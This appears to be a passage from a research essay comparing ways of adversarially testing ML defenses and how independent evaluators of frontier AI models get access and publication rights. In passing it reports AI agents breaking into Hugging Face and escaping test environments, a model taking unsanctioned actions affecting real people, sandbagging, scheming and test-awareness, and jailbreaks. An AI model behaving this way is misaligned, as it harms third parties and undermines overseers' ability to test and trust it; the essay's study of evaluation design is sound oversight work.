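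But owners can give most of this help without becoming co-authors. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) tested two defenses from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The designers had released their code and trained models, and one designer of each defense discussed it with the attackers. Athalye and Carlini reduced the accuracy of both defenses to zero, using smaller changes than the designers had considered. They called the defenses ineffective without needing the designers' agreement.

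Compared with that arrangement, co-authorship mainly gives the owners a reason to spend time on the test, since they share the credit for it.

### What it may cost

Every author of a joint paper wants to publish it. In a talk summarized in *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, 2022), a seminar report, Antonio Cinà and Maura Pintor argued that "publish or perish" leads researchers in the field to put numbers ahead of quality. Attack researchers face the same pressure, so adding one to the team doesn't remove it. If the paper proposes a new defense, the attack researcher also gains from the defense's success.

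Readers can't easily tell whether co-authors softened their findings, because they see only the final wording. Some joint papers have reported damaging results. The StruQ paper and the paper on CaMeL's computer-use version both reported successful attacks on their own systems. But the CaMeL team also had a fix to offer, and a system's owners lose less by admitting that it failed when they have a new version ready.

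The choice of partners probably matters more. Owners who won't share their code are unlikely to invite an attacker onto their paper. A joint paper on SABRE, for example, is hard to imagine. Joint papers therefore tend to involve owners who were already willing to let others test their work. And if the test goes badly, an owner can refuse to be named as a co-author.

### A study that could compare them

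Comparing published joint papers with separate ones would be misleading because a defense's owners choose whether to take part in joint work. If they agree mainly when they expect their defense to hold, joint papers will report higher robust accuracy even if co-authorship has no effect on the test.

A better study would begin with published defenses whose owners have all agreed to take part. The organizers would assign each defense at random, either to attack researchers working alone with the released code or to attack researchers working with an owner. Both groups would get the same time and computing power. A third team with much more time would then attack every defense without knowing the earlier results, and a separate program would check that every change was within the limit. For each defense, the organizers would calculate:

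error = | reported robust accuracy − lowest accuracy anyone reached with valid attacks |

The formula uses the absolute value because a faulty attack can make the reported accuracy too low, as happened at first with Fort's defense. The organizers could also check for softened findings by asking judges to compare each paper's conclusions with its results, without telling the judges who wrote the paper.

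The study would need about 72 defenses, 36 in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference if the errors had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues had thirteen. AI agents could do some of the attacking, but the result would still apply only to owners willing to cooperate.

### Adversarial collaboration in psychology

Psychologists have developed a stricter method, called adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what each result would show. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) applied this method to a dispute about how people judge probabilities.

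Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described a woman named Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Ralph Hertwig thought the error would disappear if people estimated how many women out of 100 fit each description, as long as the wording was clear. "Bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does in an invitation. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists". Kahneman predicted that people would still make the error.

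Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated each description. In two of the three experiments, they also estimated unrelated categories, such as high school teachers. The table shows the average estimates for Linda.

| Description | Experiment 1 (one unrelated category) | Experiment 2 (none) | Experiment 3 (five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
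| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Experiment 1 supported Kahneman. Under the agreed rules, each side could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig removed the unrelated category, and the error disappeared with his wording. Kahneman added five categories, and the error came back. Neither had expected the unrelated categories to matter so much. Hertwig accepted that unclear wording was only part of the explanation, and Kahneman accepted that people avoid the error under some conditions. They still disagreed about the reason, so each wrote his own discussion.

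An outside team later made more progress on the original question. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 people. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, the team found the error for Linda but not for a second character, James, and found no support for the wording explanation.

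The 2001 paper also recommends that in future collaborations the arbiter should record each side's predictions, control the data, and be free to publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. An ordinary joint paper has no such protection against an owner who dislikes the result. An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had used a similar method earlier.

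*Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed researchers who had tried the method. They found such projects hard to start and finish, but thought the method had improved their research and were keen to do more. They were judging their own work, so this is weak evidence that the method improves reliability. Kahneman summed up his own experience in a lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, by saying that "people don't change their minds."

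### The Cogitate study of consciousness

A much larger collaboration, the Cogitate Consortium, tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central role. Integrated information theory explains consciousness by a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the brain.

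In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), supporters of each theory and neutral researchers agreed on predictions and publicly registered what would count as a pass or a failure. Neutral teams then measured brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters. The theories' supporters did not collect or analyze the data.

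Both theories failed important tests. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, but the researchers did not find the second burst. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized as long as people saw the picture, but they found only brief synchronization.

The two sides interpreted these results differently. *GNW theoretical framework*, a reply in defense of workspace theory, emphasizes that the burst after the picture appeared confirmed a key prediction. Supporters of integrated information theory suggested that the measurements were too sparse to detect lasting synchronization. Only 12 of the electrodes implanted in patients' brains were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Because of this shortage, Ferrante and colleagues relaxed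 one of their rules for choosing electrodes, though they got similar results when they applied it.

Outsiders also doubted that the study had tested the theories properly, including Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper and had his own theory of consciousness (New York Times, 2025). He and others wrote an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticized the study and called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Joel Snyder, a psychologist who shared these concerns, said that other theories could have produced the same predictions. Ferrante and colleagues, whose project had taken seven years, acknowledged some overlap and declined to name a winner.

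Some supporters of both theories are still working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests they plan to run in monkeys and mice.

Defense researchers have an easier problem, because one valid adversarial example refutes a claim that none exists. Agreeing on rules in advance would help most with issues that have caused disputes, such as which version of the code to test and whether a change to an input counts as an attack if it also misleads people.

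### The NIPS 2017 contest

In a contest, many teams can attack the same defenses. Google Brain organized one for the 2017 NIPS conference, now called NeurIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) argues that such a contest is more realistic than a test by a defense's own designers, because independent attackers are trying to win.

Teams submitted 107 defenses and 156 attacks as computer programs. The organizers ran the attacks on 5,000 new images they had kept secret, and gave each program 500 seconds to process 100 images. They also measured each change from the original image and cut back any that exceeded the limit, so the bug that Fort found would not have helped an attack.

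The ranking was less useful because it used each defense's average accuracy across all the attacks, a practice for which Carlini later criticized DEEPSEC. The winning defense, from a Tsinghua University team, averaged 95.3 percent but had only 11.8 percent accuracy against the attack that worked best. The defense with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6 percent, ranked 24th.

The attackers also had no access to most of the defenses and couldn't query them while preparing their images. One exception was a model the organizers used as a baseline. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the model's developers released it after the first round, so entrants could design white-box attacks on it. Its accuracy averaged 77.3 percent but fell to 1.9 percent against the best attack.

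*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the Tsinghua team's method, which used a trained network to remove adversarial noise. About six months after the contest, Athalye and Carlini reduced the accuracy of this defense and one other to zero. With white-box access, they needed only ordinary projected gradient descent, applied to the noise remover and the classifier together. The contest entry combined four classifiers, each with its own noise remover, so it may have been somewhat harder to break than the released version.

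Better attacks soon appeared, even for outsiders without access. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports an attack that succeeded 73.0 percent of the time against three of the top defenses and the official baselines, compared with 66.4 percent for the contest's winning attack. The contest compared many methods under identical rules, using 100 cloud machines for the final round, but its scores provided little evidence of how the defenses would do against later or better-informed attackers.

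### Bounties

A bounty is an offer to pay anyone who finds a flaw. The owner pays only for successful attacks, so the attackers bear the cost of failed attempts. Someone who is in it for the money should try only if:

chance of success × payment > cost of trying

An attacker with a 5 percent chance of earning $10,000 should spend no more than $500 worth of time and computing. Bounties therefore suit flaws that many people can look for with little time or computing, such as prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. They are less suited to flaws that take an expert months to find, unless the payment is very large. If nobody claims a bounty, the defense may be strong, or skilled attackers may have decided the bounty wasn't worth their time.

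The product's owner usually decides what access to give, which flaws qualify and whether the finder may publish. In the SDMI music challenge, researchers had to give up the payment to keep their right to publish. A secret bounty can help an owner repair a product, but the product's users cannot learn what attackers found.

### Cryptography competitions and HAWK

Cryptographers often attack new designs in public for years before anyone relies on them. In 2022, the US standards agency NIST asked for new digital signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. A digital signature lets people check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. NIST received 50 submissions, accepted 40 for the first round and kept 14 for the second (NIST, 2025). Liu (2025) of NIST encouraged further attacks and asked cryptographers to look for errors in the specifications and security proofs. Nine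 candidates, including HAWK, reached the third round in May 2026 (NIST, 2026).

HAWK is based on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Its designers start with a simple lattice and disguise it with a secret transformation, which an attacker has to recover. In 2024, other researchers found a symmetry that broke one of HAWK's original security assumptions, and the designers revised the assumption. In their paper *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that a further symmetry would make it much easier to recover the secret key, but they did not know how to find one. They belonged to the same research group in Amsterdam as Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers.

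Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that two years of expert review had missed, and that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The researcher supervising the model was not a specialist in lattice cryptography. Straznickas and Weis, who wrote Anthropic's technical paper, used van Gent and Pulles's method to recover the key from the symmetry.

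The attack reduces the problem to one in about half as many dimensions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that for HAWK-512, one of the two versions intended for use, the estimated work fell from 2^150 to 2^108 operations, which is about four trillion times less but still makes the attack impractical. For HAWK-256, a smaller version the designers published as a target for attackers, the work fell from 2^64 to 2^38, and Anthropic's program can recover a key in about four hours on a large server.

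Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. They confirmed it and withdrew HAWK on July 29, the day after Anthropic published. Larger keys would have restored the lost security but made HAWK too inefficient to compete.

The earlier review had still been useful. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a human reached similar results later the same week. He thinks other researchers had already done the harder part, which was finding the right direction. But the case suggests that years of review are a poor measure of how thoroughly a design has been tested, since one well-equipped newcomer can add a great deal to that testing in a few days.

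The public process also exposed a different kind of error. HAWK's specification claimed extra protection against attackers who register specially made keys. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted this, pointing out that the software hardly checks whether a key is valid.

Open competitions work best when others can check an attack easily. Anyone can run the HAWK-256 program and see whether the recovered key signs messages. Anthropic's other result, a faster attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, can't be run from start to finish, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Attacks on machine learning defenses are usually easier to check, more like the HAWK attack, if the owners release the model.

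### Which errors each arrangement can find

The table compares the arrangements as researchers have typically used them. Organizers could change some features, for example by giving contest entrants white-box access.

| Arrangement | Attackers' incentive | Access | Main cost | Errors it is suited to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper | Shared credit | Code and the owners' knowledge | Experts' time | Misunderstood designs, wrong versions and bugs in either side's code |
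| Separate paper | Credit for breaking the defense | Released code or a rebuilt copy | Experts' time, including any rebuilding | Exaggerated claims, especially by owners who won't cooperate |
| Adversarial collaboration | A chance to prove the other side wrong | Whatever both sides agree on | Long planning and a neutral arbiter | Tests that the two sides would interpret differently |
| Contest | Ranking or prizes | Often very limited | Computing and organization | Weaknesses that show up when many teams try different attacks |
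| Bounty | Money | Set by the owner | Payment for each flaw | Flaws that many people can search for cheaply |
| Cryptography competition | Professional reputation | The full public design | Years of review | Deep design flaws and mistakes in specifications, before anyone depends on them |

When judging whether a defense is secure, I would give the most weight to attackers who had as much access as co-authors but could publish without the designers' consent. Athalye and Carlini came close to meeting this standard in 2018, as did Anthropic with HAWK. In both cases, the designers' openness made the attack easier to carry out or check, and the designers had no veto over the result.

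## How are independent safety evaluations of frontier models arranged?

Attack researchers could test many published defenses without anyone's permission because the code was public. Frontier AI developers keep most of their models and nearly all of their internal records private, so an independent evaluation usually depends on a voluntary agreement. The developer typically chooses the evaluator, decides what access to give, and can remove confidential information from the published report.

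Until 2026, most evaluators worked from outside the AI company and tested a model shortly before its release. Anthropic and OpenAI now also accept embedded assessors, who work inside the company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the evaluator involved most often.

### Testing before release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for outside evaluators, who sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. By default, evaluators get models ready for release. When a test requires it, OpenAI also provides versions that answer harmful requests, or a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Evaluators can search that text for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose.

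The contract clauses OpenAI released let evaluators publish noncommercial research only after the company approves the text in writing. They also treat everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR and by Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. But it could block a report by withholding approval. Entrants in the SDMI music challenge could keep the right to publish by turning down the prize money, but evaluators don't have that option because the restriction is a condition of access.

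In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved before the model was finished) as well as the final candidates. The testers it named were METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK government institutes. Apollo Research reports in *Scheming research* that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage in July 2026 and compared the model with pre-release checkpoints.

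Some tests are too expensive for outsiders to repeat, so they review the developer's methods instead. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and hacking. OpenAI wanted to show the worst a malicious user could do with the models. Outside reviewers, including METR, examined the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed its procedure in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. METR published a summary of its review in October 2025.

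OpenAI argued that few outsiders had the equipment to run such experiments. That is a fair reason to choose a review, but reviewers who don't run an experiment can easily miss a bug in its code. People found many of the errors in published defenses only by running the code.

### Companies testing each other

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks well and that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4. The second finding is more credible because it came from Anthropic's tests, and the company was ranking a competitor's model above its own. Anthropic said no single team could think of every useful test.

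A rival company has the expertise and computing power to test a model thoroughly. It also has a commercial reason to find flaws, though it may hold back if it expects to have its own models tested by that company next. The models were already public, so the findings could not affect the decision to release them.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For a review published in October 2025, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the full text of another risk report and judged whether Anthropic's redactions in the public version were reasonable.

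The next review, published in May, concerned the claim in Anthropic's February report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

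METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because no one had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

METR published two versions of its review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section of an Anthropic report. The original covered the report as Anthropic first supplied it, and the updated version anticipated Anthropic's corrections. An appendix explained the differences, and METR advised readers to use the original. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists the unpublished evidence METR drew on, including answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review.

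This let Anthropic reply while keeping METR's first judgment public. If METR had published only the updated version, readers might never have learned how weak the original evidence was. Readers can also tell which version of the report each criticism applies to, which was never clear in the dispute over SABRE.

Anthropic still had the right to veto a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions, and the three METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

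### The Frontier Risk Report

A single company's report can't show whether its practices are better or worse than its competitors'. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to learn whether the AI agents they use internally might act against their developers' intentions.

All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. METR also wrote private reports, and it needed each company's approval to disclose that company's confidential information. The public report says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

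This procedure covered models the public could not yet use and set the same dates for every company. But participation was voluntary, so, as with joint papers, the companies most willing to take part may be the ones with the least to hide.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

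Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights than it gives METR.

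EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions only for categories of sensitive information defined in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

METR published its first high-access assessment on November 5. The work ran from August 12, two months before the announcement, to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year's work for one person. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free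 use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

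For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it had described in October. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, but they can't check METR's reasoning the way anyone with a model can check an adversarial example.

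METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

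The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such figures to judge when its models need closer attention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. OpenAI gives each a separate task.

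Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Six people will spend four months on this, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.

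Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access at any time and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, even if those results are the most worrying. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, including any results about internal models, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee.

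Apollo Research accepted different limits, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule on employee statements could prevent misunderstandings, such as treating one employee's guess as company policy. It also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but embarrassing statement out of the report if Apollo has no other evidence for it.

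OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles include time to fix problems first. Carlini had likewise given OpenAI time to repair ChatGPT. Delay makes sense when attackers could exploit a finding. There is less reason to delay a finding that outsiders can't exploit directly, such as evidence that a company's safety test is badly designed.

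Some of the assessors have other ties to OpenAI. Apollo Research has run joint studies with the company, including one of a training method meant to keep models from scheming, or secretly working against their developer. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned this down. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

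Apollo Research's assessment focuses on specific claims by OpenAI, such as the claim that training gave models no incentive to undermine oversight. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims in this way. Such claims, like those about image defenses, are much easier to refute than to verify.

### Testing by the UK government

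The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so its budget doesn't depend on the companies it tests, but it has generally relied on them to provide access voluntarily. In December 2026, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*).

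The institute disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. This made the attack easier, so the result may overstate what the models could do on the network as designed. The models' safeguards were off, and nobody was defending the network. But the institute had not planted any weaknesses, and both models did original security research to get in. The institute still said the result supported OpenAI's own decision to rate both models "Critical".

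A mistake by an outside evaluator can favor either side. The error in the attack on Fort's defense also helped the attackers, but the institute reported its own error with the result, so readers could take it into account immediately.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but doesn't require an outsider to run every test. A voluntary code of practice asks companies to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

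The European Commission has been able to enforce the law's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. Under these powers, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, so the developer no longer chooses the evaluator. The Commission can also demand access, including to source code. It can restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026).

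It is less clear how far the law covers models that a company is still testing. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments, some lawyers argued that a research exemption excluded such tests from the law, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to disclose a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

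### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | Who paid | Access | Time | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pre-release testing, 2025 terms | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless the evaluator declined | Models ready for release, with more if needed | Varied | OpenAI approved the text |
| Review of gpt-oss methods | OpenAI | Not stated | Methods and results | Several weeks | OpenAI and METR each published an account |
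| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other | The two companies | Not stated | Released models with some safeguards relaxed | Not stated | Each company published its own results |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Four companies agreed to METR | Not stated | Most capable internal models and their chains of thought | 4 weeks | METR, but companies approved confidential details |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Anthropic | No payment, free use of models | Private risk report, internal data and interviews | 11 weeks | METR, but Anthropic could redact non-public information |
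| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated | Selected models, training data and staff | 4 months | Apollo, with redactions and limits on using interviews |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | No payment, free computing | A few models, selected tests and transcripts | 6 weeks | Transluce, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | UK government | Models with safeguards off, in the December test | Not stated | The institute published its own results |

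### Is the testing long enough?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who test only a finished model, shortly before release, start too late, because the model may already have caused harm inside the developer. The risk also depends on how the developer monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which an outsider can't learn from the model alone. Some models also recognize when they are being tested, so their behavior in a test may be misleading. Apollo says the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before a final test could have caught it.

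GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every three months. OpenAI did give evaluators early checkpoints of o3, so not all of its outside testing came at the end. OpenAI also describes the current assessments as a first phase. Transluce expects a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the details are not final.

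Longer access helps only if evaluators have enough people to use it. If Apollo's six evaluators work full-time for four months, they will put in about two person-years of work, four times as much as METR's team did at Anthropic. But they will still see only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

### How much control do developers keep?

Critics of OpenAI's program say this access is much narrower than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees from reporting problems their managers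 would prefer to hide.

Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until the company fired him, accused it of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with assessors, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the safety claims under review. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

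AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, had proposed a standard two months earlier. It calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, full editorial control and protection from retaliation. Companies could redact information only temporarily and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy or intellectual property. The signatories include Florian Tramèr and people from METR and Transluce, who have a professional interest in better terms.

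Anthropic's November redactions might satisfy part of this standard, since information that helps competitors can count as intellectual property. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and readers can't judge whether it removed too much.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence and early warning threshold, which partly answers the concern about closeness but not the one about authority.

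Anthropic has compared the METR team to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but bank examiners have legal powers that a bank can't withdraw. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

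## What does this history imply for the design of those evaluations?

If evaluators of frontier models settle the rules of a test in advance, they can avoid many of the disputes that arose over published defenses. The lessons of this history apply best to tests of safeguards, such as the filters and training meant to stop a chatbot from helping criminals, and less well to tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave.

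### Eight precautions

The developer should start by writing down what the safeguard prevents, whom it is meant to stop and what would count as a failure. Fort argued only after his defense was attacked that some of the altered pictures shouldn't count, because they fooled people too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* suggests turning usage policies into requirements, so that a ban on malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that wants to stop novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

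The system has to stay the same throughout the test. Carlini broke four versions of SABRE, and outsiders still couldn't tell which one had produced the published results. Commercial safeguards are harder to hold fixed because developers keep improving them. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. Evaluators can attack a fixed copy and separately measure how quickly developers fix flaws.

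The attackers should know exactly how the safeguards work. Fort's defense looked much stronger against AutoAttack, which was not designed for it, than against the adaptive attack by Zhang and colleagues. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also recommends separating the attackers from the people who built the safeguards, so that they don't share the same blind spots, and giving the attackers extra advantages, because a real criminal might put in much more effort.

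A failed attack means little unless readers know how hard the attackers tried. Adversarial logit pairing failed only when attackers searched for longer, and the success rates that Narisetty and colleagues cite for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 rose steeply with repeated attempts. Evaluators should therefore set a limit on attackers' effort in advance and report how success grew with effort. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, similarly reports that the institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next.

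Evaluators also need to show that they could have found a weakness if there was one. Most of the owners' attacks that Zimmermann and colleagues checked couldn't reliably find a planted weakness. Researchers have begun to run comparable checks on frontier models. In December 2025, UK AISI published an "auditing game" that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose.

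Someone other than the attackers should check each success with separate software. This would have exposed the oversized changes in the first attack on Fort's defense before publication.

The developer should be able to correct and answer the findings before publication, but not block them. The Glaze team and its attackers both found errors by exchanging code. A legal threat, by contrast, delayed the SDMI paper by about four months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the developer's objections and the auditors' answers, and sending unresolved disputes to a process such as arbitration.

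A developer can also publish its reply alongside the evaluator's report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic and UK AISI published separate investigations on the same day, so readers could compare them.

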